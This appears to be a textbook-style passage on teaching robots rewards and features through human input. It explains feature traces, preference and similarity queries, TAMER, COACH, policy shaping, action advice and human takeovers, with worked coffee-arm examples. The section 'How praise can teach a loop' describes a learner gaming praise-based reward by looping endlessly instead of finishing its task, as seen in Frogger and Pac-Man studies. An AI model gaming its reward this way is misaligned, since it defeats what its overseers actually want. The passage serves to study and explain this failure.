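### How a missing feature corrupts the goal

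Suppose the arm at the desk has two routes, again with invented numbers. Path A is 2 metres long and passes over the laptop. Path B is 3 metres long and avoids it. The owner picks B, and two explanations fit:

- She dislikes length (−1 per metre) and laptops (−2). Path A scores −2 − 2 = −4, and path B scores −3.
- She likes long paths (+1 per metre) and doesn't care about laptops. Path A scores 2, and path B scores 3.

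Path B scores one point higher under both explanations, so the noisy-choice model gives it the same probability under each, 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Her choice therefore can't show which explanation is right, and neither could a hundred more choices between the same two paths.

If the arm has no measure of laptops, the first explanation isn't available, and the learner can only fit a weight to length. If the owner picks B in 73% of many trials, the weight that fits best is +1 per metre, and more trials only make the learner more certain of it. In a room without a laptop, the arm will then take the 3-metre path where its owner would usually take the 2-metre one, and it would choose a 10-metre path over either.

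An arm that does measure laptops can ask its owner whether the laptop mattered. If her answers to such questions are right 90% of the time, a "yes" is nine times as likely if the laptop mattered as if it didn't, so it moves even odds to 9 to 1. A comparison in a room without a laptop would also help, because the two explanations predict opposite choices there, but one choice moves even odds only to 0.73/0.27, or 2.7 to 1, and two that agree move them to 7.4 to 1. The advantage of asking depends on how well she knows her own reasons, which varies a great deal from person to person. If she is right 73% of the time, her answer is as informative as one such comparison, and if she is right 60% of the time, it is less informative.

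### Giving the arm a new measurement

Asking about the laptop works only if the arm can already measure how close it is to the laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a person to teach the missing measurement.

The method starts when the person pushes the arm off its planned path. The robot first has to decide whether any feature it knows could explain the push. It works out how the push changed the known features and finds the most efficient push that would have produced the same change. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer account of the method, calculates the robot's confidence in its features as

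β proportional to 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

Here a is the person's push and a* is the most efficient one. Suppose the arm's only feature is its height above the desk. The owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with a force of 5, and it also sinks slightly. A downward push of 1 would have lowered it just as much, so β is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. If she had pushed down with a force of 5 where 4.8 would have been enough, β would have been about 0.5. When β falls below a threshold set by the engineers, the robot treats the push as a sign that a feature is missing. A clumsy push also lowers β, so if the threshold is too high, the robot will ask for lessons it doesn't need.

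Next, the robot asks for *feature traces*, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The owner holds the gripper above the laptop, moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, and repeats this from different heights and in different directions. She doesn't have to put a number on how close each position is, which people do unreliably. If a trace can't start at full strength or end at zero, she can rate how strong the feature is at each end.

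A small neural network then learns from the order of the states in each trace. If φ(s) is the strength the network gives to state s, training uses

P(s is stronger than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisy-choice formula again, applied to a feature instead of a reward. Training raises the probability that the feature is stronger in each state than in the ones after it. Extra pairs teach the network that the feature is equally strong at all the starting points and equally weak at all the end points. The traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length contains 39 × 38/2 = 741 pairs. Ten traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 that match starts with starts and ends with ends. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than 7,500 separate judgements.

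Finally, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It adjusts the weight in proportion to how much the push changed the feature's total along the path. If closeness to the laptop totals 8 on the planned path and 3 on the pushed path, and the step size is 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × (3 − 8) = −0.5. The robot now penalizes closeness and plans a new path.

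An engineer might teach the arm about feet in a similar way, by filming a colleague slowly sliding her feet out from under a chair and using the film as a trace. But the network can only build a feature from what the raw input contains, so more traces won't help if the arm's camera can't see under tables.

### What happened on the robot

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with six features, including distance from the table, the tilt of a coffee cup and horizontal distance from a laptop. An expert gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the two hardest. The researchers checked the learned features at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network and generally shrank with more traces. The network did worst on a feature that penalised passing between two objects, learning its general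 shape but not the details.

They also compared the method with *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations and raw input, so it must also learn the features. In each of three tasks, both methods started with two features and lacked a third. An expert provided up to ten traces for their method and up to ten full demonstrations for the neural network. The demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 states each.

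The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data and improved steadily as the data increased. The rewards learned from demonstrations did not improve steadily, and they varied widely depending on which demonstrations the network received. When the robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the paths based on taught features also scored better under the true reward.

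However, the researchers had to help the feature network too. Its input contained 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, along with the gripper's orientation. When they trained it on positions and orientation together, it learned coincidental patterns, so they gave it only one or the other for each feature. So they had already decided which measurements were relevant, which is part of what the method is meant to teach.

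Twelve people who were new to the method also tried it, using a simulated arm because of the pandemic. Each gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network and less accurate than the expert's, although the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant. Rewards built on these features beat rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. An expert still supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the study doesn't show that novices can teach the whole reward.

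The participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. This result is more encouraging than that of the study of imaginary rental homes, where people who considered themselves introspective did no better than others, but it comes from only 12 people.

All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Nobody knows yet whether people can use traces to teach a feature they respond to without noticing it, as the waiter did with feet. Bobu and colleagues also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, which people may not know how to show, and with hard limits, which don't weaken gradually along a trace. In the longer account, people taught every feature from scratch before demonstrating the task. This beat deep inverse reinforcement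 learning most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in the simulator.

### Asking for a reason with each choice

Answering a question takes much less effort than moving a robot arm. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two drives by a simulated car and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference, a follow-up they call a *feature query*. They built their learner on the assumption that people tend to name the feature that accounts for most of the difference in reward, which depends on both the feature's weight and how much the two drives differ on it.

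Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the follow-up question. The researchers fitted a reward to each set, and the students chose between the resulting cars in ten new situations. They picked the car trained with reasons 74% of the time. They generally liked giving reasons and rated the questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness. But the study gave both methods the same number of comparisons, not the same amount of time. Twenty comparisons with reasons take 40 answers, and 40 plain comparisons might have trained an equally good car.

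Some of the benefit may also have come from easier comparisons. In a pilot, people chose much more consistently when they were also asked the follow-up question, and β, the measure of reliability, rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that increase means picking the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The system had looked for pairs that differed on only a few features so that the follow-up would have a clear answer, and such pairs are simpler to compare. A designer could choose pairs this way without asking for reasons.

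The learner learned more from simulated users when they could answer "I don't know" to the follow-up. After 40 rounds, it gave a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones, compared with 0.6 when users had to name a feature every time. To the researchers' surprise, learning became much worse when the learner also tried to predict and avoid questions people would skip.

Feature queries can't reveal a missing feature, because people choose from a list that the designers wrote. People also have to understand the features on the list. If the list included "something else", people who chose it would at least show the designers that the list was incomplete, and the designers could then ask for traces.

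Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use the features people don't mention. They ask someone which of two mushrooms she prefers, which she prefers on each feature, such as colour or shape, and which features mattered to her choice. If she mentions only colour as mattering, the learner assumes the other features made no difference. It then creates new comparisons in which the two mushrooms swap shapes, weights or smells while her preference stays the same.

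If the mushrooms differ on all six features and she mentions one, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the other five, so her choice becomes 32 comparisons. It becomes eight if she mentions three features and stays at one if she mentions all six. This fits the results, in which the method's advantage over plain comparisons was largest when few features affected the reward.

The assumption can be wrong, because people may mention only their main reason. Suppose the coffee arm's owner prefers a path that avoids the laptop and is also shorter and smoother than the alternative. Avoiding the laptop is worth 2 points to her, and the other two advantages are worth 1.5 points each. She says she chose it "because of the laptop". The learner then swaps the two paths' lengths and smoothness and records that she would still choose the path that avoids the laptop. That path is now 2 points ahead for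 avoiding the laptop but 3 points behind on length and smoothness, so she would probably reject it.

In a test with real descriptions of flight preferences, Peng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 read each description and list the relevant features. The method needed fewer comparisons than the usual approach, even though the descriptions were messy. The researchers also recruited 36 people online to judge mushrooms, with 12 answering each type of question. The richer answers again produced more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons.

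The extra effort is harder to judge. People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer than those who made plain comparisons and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also described the important features showed no detectable increase in time or frustration. This is odd if they made the same feature-by-feature comparisons and wrote a description as well, and with 12 people in each group it may be due to chance. The participants were also following scoring rules from the researchers, so they knew exactly which features mattered. People judging by their own taste might not know this.

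### Finding features that nobody names

A learner may be able to find a missing feature from ordinary comparisons, without asking about it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues tested this with 15 licensed drivers. They started with four hand-written features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Each driver made 100 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a neural network as a fifth feature. They then predicted each driver's answers to 75 further comparisons.

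The extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best. With only those four, the cars trained by 14 of the drivers drove almost identically, but the extra feature revealed differences between the drivers.

Learning the fifth feature takes no extra effort beyond the comparisons, but the feature is hard to describe. It combined aspects of heading, speed and distance from the other car differently for each driver, so an owner who wanted to check it would have little to inspect. It was also limited by the network's inputs, which included the distance between the two cars but not which was in front. The network therefore could not learn that a driver preferred to be ahead. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two cases, one driver's network learned that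 preference.

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three paths and ask which two are most alike, without mentioning features or preferences. Someone may judge two different-looking paths to be alike because both stay close to the table and far from the laptop. The answers therefore give clues about what people pay attention to, even if they couldn't list it.

A neural network turns each path into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar paths together and dissimilar ones apart. For each answer, it reduces

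loss = max(d(similar pair) − d(one of the pair, odd one out) + margin, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists. If the similar paths are 3 apart, the odd one out is 2 away and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. Once the similar paths are 1 apart and the odd one is 4 away, the loss is zero. The training does this for both members of the similar pair. A second network then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using these lists as its features.

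On a simulated robot arm, 100 similarity questions weren't enough to help. With 1,000, the method beat every alternative the researchers tried, including networks that learned their features from the same number of preference questions. In a study with ten people, who answered 100 similarity and 100 preference questions each, the learned features predicted the true ones twice as well as an untrained network's features. They also improved predictions of people's preferences, but by much less than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when paths differed in both height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the viewing angle misled others.

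A thousand questions is too many for one owner, but many people can share the work because similarity questions don't depend on anyone's particular goal. For the same reason, many rewards can use the learned features. Features that Bobu and colleagues trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for a tenth person as features trained on answers that included her own. However, the researchers had explained the two important features to everyone beforehand, so this doesn't show that people who had never discussed the task would agree on what makes two paths alike.

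### Marking the moments to remember

Sometimes the feature that matters is something the machine observed earlier. If the owner wants the arm to come back on the side it went out on, it has to remember one moment of the outward trip. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) let a person mark such moments with *memory dependency pairs*. A pair (p, q) means that the machine should recall what it observed at step p when it decides what to do at step q. The owner would pair the moment the arm passed her papers on the way out with the moment it has to choose a side on the way back.

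The learner is a transformer, a kind of neural network that gives each earlier step an attention weight when it decides on the next action. Normally it learns these weights only by trying to copy the demonstrated actions. Yue and colleagues add a penalty when the weights in one part of the network don't match the marked pairs:

total loss = imitation loss + 10 × memory loss

They tested this on six simulated tasks that require memory. In Mortar Mayhem, for example, the machine sees a series of commands and has to carry them out later. In Hallway, it has to find the corridor with an object that matches one in the first room.

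| Task | Success without marks | Success with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | 20.8% | 99.8% |
| Mystery Path | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Searing Spotlights | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Hallway | 53.2% | 99.9% |
| Ordering | 59.4% | 99.9% |
| Counting | 6.0% | 6.5% |

The gains on Searing Spotlights and Counting were not statistically significant. In Searing Spotlights, the machine had to remember everything it had done so far, so the marks didn't single anything out. Without marks, the averages for Mortar Mayhem, Hallway and Ordering were low, but the machine learned each task almost perfectly in some training runs and hardly at all in others.

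Marking a demonstration takes longer than recording one, but only a small share of demonstrations needs marks. Someone took 8 minutes 20 seconds to record ten demonstrations of Mortar Mayhem and another 21 minutes 6 seconds to mark them. Marking 400 of the 4,000 demonstrations was enough for complete success, while the transformer without marks needed 16,000 demonstrations to do as well. Yue and colleagues calculate that marking took one-sixteenth of the time needed to record more demonstrations. However, they count all 16,000 demonstrations as extra recording, although both methods need the first 4,000. Counting only the 12,000 extra demonstrations, marking would take about 14 hours and recording about 167, which makes marking about 12 times faster. The same correction reduces the advantage on Hallway from 14 times faster to about 7.

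These are estimates, because a program made the marks used in training. People would make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes varies by task. In Mortar Mayhem, errors of around five steps in the remembered moment did no harm, but errors of around 20 steps lowered success to about its level without marks. In Hallway, errors of a step or two at both ends of each pair cut success to between 20% and 25%. A person who is vague about when something happened could therefore undo much of the benefit.

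### Using a language model to choose features

A language model can help select features. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn descriptions of flights into lists of relevant features, so people did not have to tick boxes. Masked IRL, a method Hwang and colleagues developed for robots, builds the selection into the reward model's training.

Given the instruction "stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant among the arm's 19 input numbers. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

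masking loss = sum over irrelevant inputs of |reward after the change − reward before|

If the reward for a position is −2.0, and changing the table's recorded height makes it −2.6, the penalty is 0.6. The reward model gradually learns to ignore the table. A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but if the language model marked the laptop as irrelevant by mistake, the reward model would receive no information about it. With a penalty, the laptop's position stays in the input, so the demonstrations can still influence how the reward model uses it.

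When a second model, GPT-5, finds several plausible meanings for a vague instruction, Masked IRL keeps them all as additional training examples. Hwang and colleagues report that the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations.

People still have to give the demonstrations and instructions, and engineers have to choose the 19 numbers and describe them in words. The language model can only pick from those numbers, so if the waiter told it to watch customers' feet, it would have no matching number to mark. It also relies on general common sense, which should work well for laptops and hot coffee but may fail when an owner has an unusual reason for an instruction. If she says "be careful by the window" because sunlight blinds the arm's camera, the model could easily interpret this as concern about the glass.

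Hwang and colleagues also describe systems in which a language model writes the reward function from a person's instruction. This can save people from designing features, but each new preference needs a new reward function. Someone also has to check each function, and an owner who can't read it would have to judge it by watching the arm.

### Whether large networks need the help

Sutton's argument about built-in knowledge suggests that much of the effort spent teaching features will be temporary. Given enough examples, a large network may learn the features on its own, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

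Some of the evidence supports him. The transformer without marks learned what to remember in Mortar Mayhem once it had four times as many demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues accept that the weaknesses of deep inverse reinforcement learning might also disappear with more data. Their comparison used a small network, with two layers of 128 units, and at most ten demonstrations per task. It shows that teaching features is better when data is scarce, as it usually is for someone with a new robot, but it provides little evidence about how a large network already trained on millions of images would do.

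More data helps only if it is varied. If the laptop always sits on the shortest route, someone has to move the laptop or ask the owner about it, no matter how large the network is.

Training on the wrong kind of data can be worse than not training at all. In the simulations with similarity questions, Bobu and colleagues were surprised to find that an untrained network often provided a better starting point than one that had learned its features from preference questions. The trained network had learned coincidences that held for one set of goals but not the next. When the researchers divided the same number of preference questions among 50 simulated people in the simpler of their two environments, the resulting features predicted the true ones less well than the untrained network's did.

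Large pretrained models change what people still have to teach. A model that can already recognise a laptop in a photograph doesn't need ten traces to learn what one is, but the owner still has to show or tell it that she cares about hers. Whether a customer's feet predict that they will stand up, however, is a fact about customers, so a network could learn it from enough recordings without the waiter's help. But if customers stand up in only 20 of every 1,000 recordings, as in the earlier example, collecting enough recordings would take far longer than the half-hour it took the engineer to ask the waiter.

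## Teaching through advice and correction

Someone who watches a machine practise can help it without writing a rule or teaching it a feature. The coffee arm's owner can say "good" or "bad" after a movement, tell the arm which way to go, or take hold of it and steer. She doesn't need to do the job well herself. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this kind of teacher to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes who perform far better than the coach could. The difficulty for the engineer is that "good" can mean several things, and each meaning calls for a different learning method.

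### Three meanings of "good"

"Good" could be a reward, like the points for delivering a cup, and the machine should then collect as much reward as it can. It could be a judgement that the movement will turn out well in the long run, so the machine only has to choose movements the owner would approve of. Or it could mean "better than what you usually do".

The third meaning has a standard measure in reinforcement learning, called the *advantage*:

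A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of state s, as before, and Q(s, a) is what that value would be if the machine first took action a and then behaved as usual. In the earlier invented example, going straight over the laptop lost 10 points on average and going round it lost 1.1. Suppose a third route, along the laptop's edge, loses 4. While the arm nearly always goes straight over, the edge route has an advantage of −4 − (−10) = +6, so the owner says "good". Once the arm nearly always goes round, the same route has an advantage of −4 − (−1.1) = −2.9, so she says "bad". If the engineer treats both remarks as judgments of the edge route alone, the owner will seem to have contradicted herself.

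MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people do judge in this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to its first step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the first group differed reliably from the others. The effect may be weaker when trainers have to work out for themselves how good the learner is.

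### How praise can teach a loop

Treating praise as reward is convenient because ordinary reinforcement learning can then use it without changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that added 0.5 points for approval and subtracted 0.5 for disapproval, and learned useful behaviour as long as the trainer was consistent.

But reinforcement learning maximises the total, so it favours any behaviour that lets the machine earn the same praise again. Suppose the owner gives the arm 1 point each time it swings away from the laptop, nothing when it drifts back, and 3 points when it delivers the cup. In this invented case, the discount on later rewards, γ, is 0.9, and the arm can deliver the cup in three steps or swing back and forth forever:

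- Swing away, carry on, deliver: 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43
- Swing away, drift back, repeat: 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The arm gets more reward by never delivering the coffee. If the owner subtracted a point each time the arm drifted back, the loop would be worth only 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53. Potential-based shaping does this systematically by designing extra rewards that cancel out around a loop, but few people would think to do it while commenting on an arm's movements.

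In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues found such loops in two small computer games. In Frogger, where the player crosses a busy road, counting approval as more than 1 point could trap the learner in an endless loop when feedback was rare or unreliable, so they had to keep the value at 1, although reaching the other side was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

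### Predicting approval

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) removes the incentive to loop by ignoring future praise. The method (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns to predict how much the trainer would approve of each available action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before commenting on it, so the machine doesn't have to add them up again.

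In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of how much an action changes each feature. After each comment, the method adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (h − predicted h) × f

Here h is the trainer's comment as a number, f is the change in the feature, and α is the learning step size. Suppose the arm's only feature is its distance from the laptop, with a weight of 0.1. A movement that adds 2 units of distance then has a predicted approval of 0.2. If the owner gives it +1, the prediction was too low by 0.8. With α at 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, to 0.26. If she gives no response, the weight stays the same, since she may have stopped paying attention.

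People can't comment on single actions when a machine acts several times a second. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore spread each comment over several recent actions. In one of their tests, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, choosing an action about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that when a trainer pressed a key to comment, the comment referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. An action that ends just as the trainer presses the key gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

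Their main test was Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together to clear lines. Nine people trained the program with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. After two practice runs, which aren't included in the game count, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. The methods Knox and Stone compared it with, which learned from the game's score, had reached at most five lines by then. However, one of those methods cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

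In Mountain Car, the cars of 19 trainers did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts and about as well after that. The five least successful trainers' cars did somewhat worse. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

A machine can become more skilled than its trainer, because the trainer only has to recognise good play. *Deep TAMER* (2017) reports that people took 15 minutes to train a neural network to play the Atari game Bowling, and that most of the resulting programs played better than their trainers.

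### Comparing with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action's merit doesn't depend on how the machine usually behaves. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards over time, so they chose a learning method that could follow gradual changes. MacGlashan and colleagues build the changing standard into the method itself. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), takes each comment as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy:

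change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this formula, θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, f is the trainer's feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. ∇π is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by the probability corrects for the machine receiving more feedback on the actions it takes more often.

Suppose the arm chooses between two routes and takes the detour 30% of the time. With α = 1 and a standard formula for turning preferences into probabilities, one comment of +1 raises this to 63%. If the arm already takes the detour 90% of the time, the same comment raises it only to 92%. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Trainers can't see the machine's probabilities, so they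 have to estimate its habits by watching it.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. It made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH applied each comment to decisions at least six steps old to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

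The trainer could also choose how far back a comment reached. The effect of +1 or −1 shrank by 5% with each earlier decision, so a decision made about a second and a half before the comment received only a tenth of it. The effect of +4 shrank by only 0.01% per decision, so a decision made a minute earlier still received 83% of it. The trainer could therefore teach with a lure, as animal trainers do. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole journey with a +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

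TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at the two that combined several parts. It also forgot earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it moved forward.

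TAMER had treated the single word of praise as a lower score than the earlier burst. Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted approval is 10 for staying and 5 for moving. If the method moves its prediction 60% of the way towards each new score, a score of +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 10 − 0.6 × 9 = 4.6, so moving now has the higher predicted approval. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. However, the robot study is a demonstration rather than a fair comparison, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to support.

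Zhang and colleagues describe some ordinary trainers who mostly praise, some who mostly punish and some who say very little. They report that how well each learning method works depends on whether the feedback means what the method assumes. Silence is ambiguous too, but instructions can help. In one experiment they cite, telling trainers how the machine would interpret silence changed what the trainers meant by it. An engineer could therefore tell the owner at the start that saying nothing means "carry on".

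### Weighing a trainer's word against experience

Griffith and colleagues convert feedback into neither a reward nor a prediction of approval. They treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is correct, and combine it with what the machine has learned for itself. They call this *policy shaping*. The probability that an action is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

where C is the assumed probability that any one comment is correct, and d is the number of approvals of that action minus the number of disapprovals. If C is 0.5, the comments are no better than coin tosses and the result is always one half. The machine multiplies this probability by the one its own experience gives the action, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

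In an invented example, the arm's experience gives a probability of 0.3 to going round the laptop (action a) and 0.7 to going over it (action b). The owner's comments give d = +2 for a and d = −1 for b.

| | C = 0.8 | C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a is right, from comments alone | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Probability that b is right, from comments alone | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| a: own probability × comments | 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
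| b: own probability × comments | 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.32 |
| Final probability of a | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The arm now takes the detour more often than not when its owner is reliable. It still usually goes over the laptop when the owner is unreliable, though slightly less often than before.

This version allows for several right actions in the same situation. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed only one right action, so praise for a also counted against b. Under that assumption, the final probabilities of a would be 0.96 and 0.44.

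Policy shaping was tested with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and scored on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without feedback. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for treating feedback as reward. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping's scores fell to 0.13 and 0.22. A rival method that used feedback to bias the choice of action scored higher in Pac-Man (0.25) but lower in Frogger (0.09). On a larger Frogger board, policy shaping still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference without retuning.

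An engineer has to supply C, the estimate of how often the teacher is right, and a poor estimate can waste the feedback. When the teacher was right 80% of the time but the researchers set C to 0.55, the learner did little better than it would have alone. Overestimating C sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

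The engineer could estimate C for a human trainer by checking whether the person gives the same answer twice, but this check misses errors the person repeats out of habit. If the owner approves a left swing five times because she is used to her old lamp, and C is 0.8, the formula gives a 99.9% probability that swinging left is correct.

### Telling the machine what to do

*Action advice* tells the machine what to do next, whereas comments come after it has acted. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) cites research in which non-experts preferred giving advice to giving criticism. But advice requires more knowledge. The owner may see that the arm has botched a delivery without knowing what it should have done.

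Frazier and Riedl used Minecraft, a game with a three-dimensional world made of blocks. Their learner had to get through a corridor of hedges to a character on the far side of a map. It saw only the screen, and much of the corridor looked the same, so it was hard to tell from the image which way to go. The learner earned 15,000 points for reaching the character and 1,500 each for the entrance and exit of the corridor, and it lost half a point for every action.

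The adviser was a program that knew the map. It gave advice either 5% or 1% of the time, with either 100% or 50% accuracy. Accurate and frequent advice worked best, but learners with 50% accurate advice still did better than one with no advice, even though the unadvised learner had 1,500 actions per attempt instead of 1,000.

The result depends on what "50% accurate" means here. The program gave the best advice half the time and random advice the other half, and some of the random advice would have been right by chance. In a corridor where the learner should go north, if the random advice is equally likely to be any of the four compass directions, the program advises north 62.5% of the time and south 12.5% of the time. Each piece of advice the learner follows moves it half a step north on average, while random exploration makes no progress on average.

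The learner also used advice only when it had little confidence in its own choice, so bad advice usually replaced something close to a guess. Because it kept learning from the game's rewards, it could find out that a piece of advice had been wrong.

A person's errors may be more harmful. If an adviser mixed up north and south half the time, the advice would also be 50% accurate, but a learner who followed it would make no progress on average. An adviser with a consistent false belief about the map could do even more harm by sending the learner to the same dead end every time. The Minecraft result is therefore good evidence that learners can cope with careless advice, but little evidence that they can cope with mistaken advice.

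One of the two methods in the study repeated the advised direction for two steps unless new advice arrived. It learned faster than the other method, which used each piece of advice once. The researchers think the repetition helped the learner keep going through the parts of the corridor that looked alike.

A person can also say how to change an action without naming the right one. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes an earlier method by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, also called COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans). The person gives +1 for more and −1 for less, which suits a quantity such as speed. The method also learns to predict this feedback. If the owner keeps saying "slower" in the same situation, the prediction strengthens and the corrections grow. If she alternates between "slower" and "faster", the corrections stay small, so the speed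 can settle somewhere in between.

### Taking over the controls

When a robot handles objects, the right movement can be hard to describe. The person can instead take control briefly and let the robot learn from what she does.

Takeovers provide examples that demonstrations leave out. A robot that copies demonstrations learns what to do in the situations its teacher encountered, but the teacher rarely gets into trouble. If the robot has a 1% chance of a small error at each of 100 steps, it will make at least one error in 63% of its attempts, and it may then have no example to follow. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a well-known weakness of imitation. One remedy is to record what the teacher does in the situations the robot reaches.

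Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL. It works as follows:

1. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
2. The engineers train a classifier to tell from the robot's observations whether the task is complete. The robot gets a reward for completing it and nothing otherwise.
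3. The robot practises while a person watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller, when it needs help.
4. The robot learns from equal shares of the demonstrations and the data from practice.

The system learns a value Q for each action by moving it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The person's movements enter this calculation in the same way as the robot's own, so the robot doesn't have to treat them as correct. It can discover that a different movement works better. With γ = 0.99, for example, completing a task after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the start and completing it after 180 steps is worth 0.16, so the robot has a reason to become faster than its teacher.

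HIL-SERL trained one or two robot arms to assemble parts of a car dashboard, a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf, and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. The researchers found the human corrections crucial, particularly for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

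Training times of 1 to 2.5 hours are short for a robot, but someone who supervises throughout has to spend that time watching, in addition to the time needed to record demonstrations and prepare the classifier. That's reasonable for a factory that will repeat the task thousands of times, but a lot for an owner who wants her coffee carried across one desk.

Later work tries to get more from each intervention. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a system that uses a robot's uncertainty to bring in human help, and another that learns from corrections how to recover during long tasks. Other systems use corrections to improve large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a new method with HIL-SERL and two others on five tasks with a real robot arm, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. For each task, the robot starts with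 20 successful demonstrations, then practices with human corrections. The evaluation measures how often the robot succeeds alone, how much help it needs, and how efficiently it works. These measures are needed together because a high success rate during training may only mean that someone keeps stepping in to help.

### When the task changes

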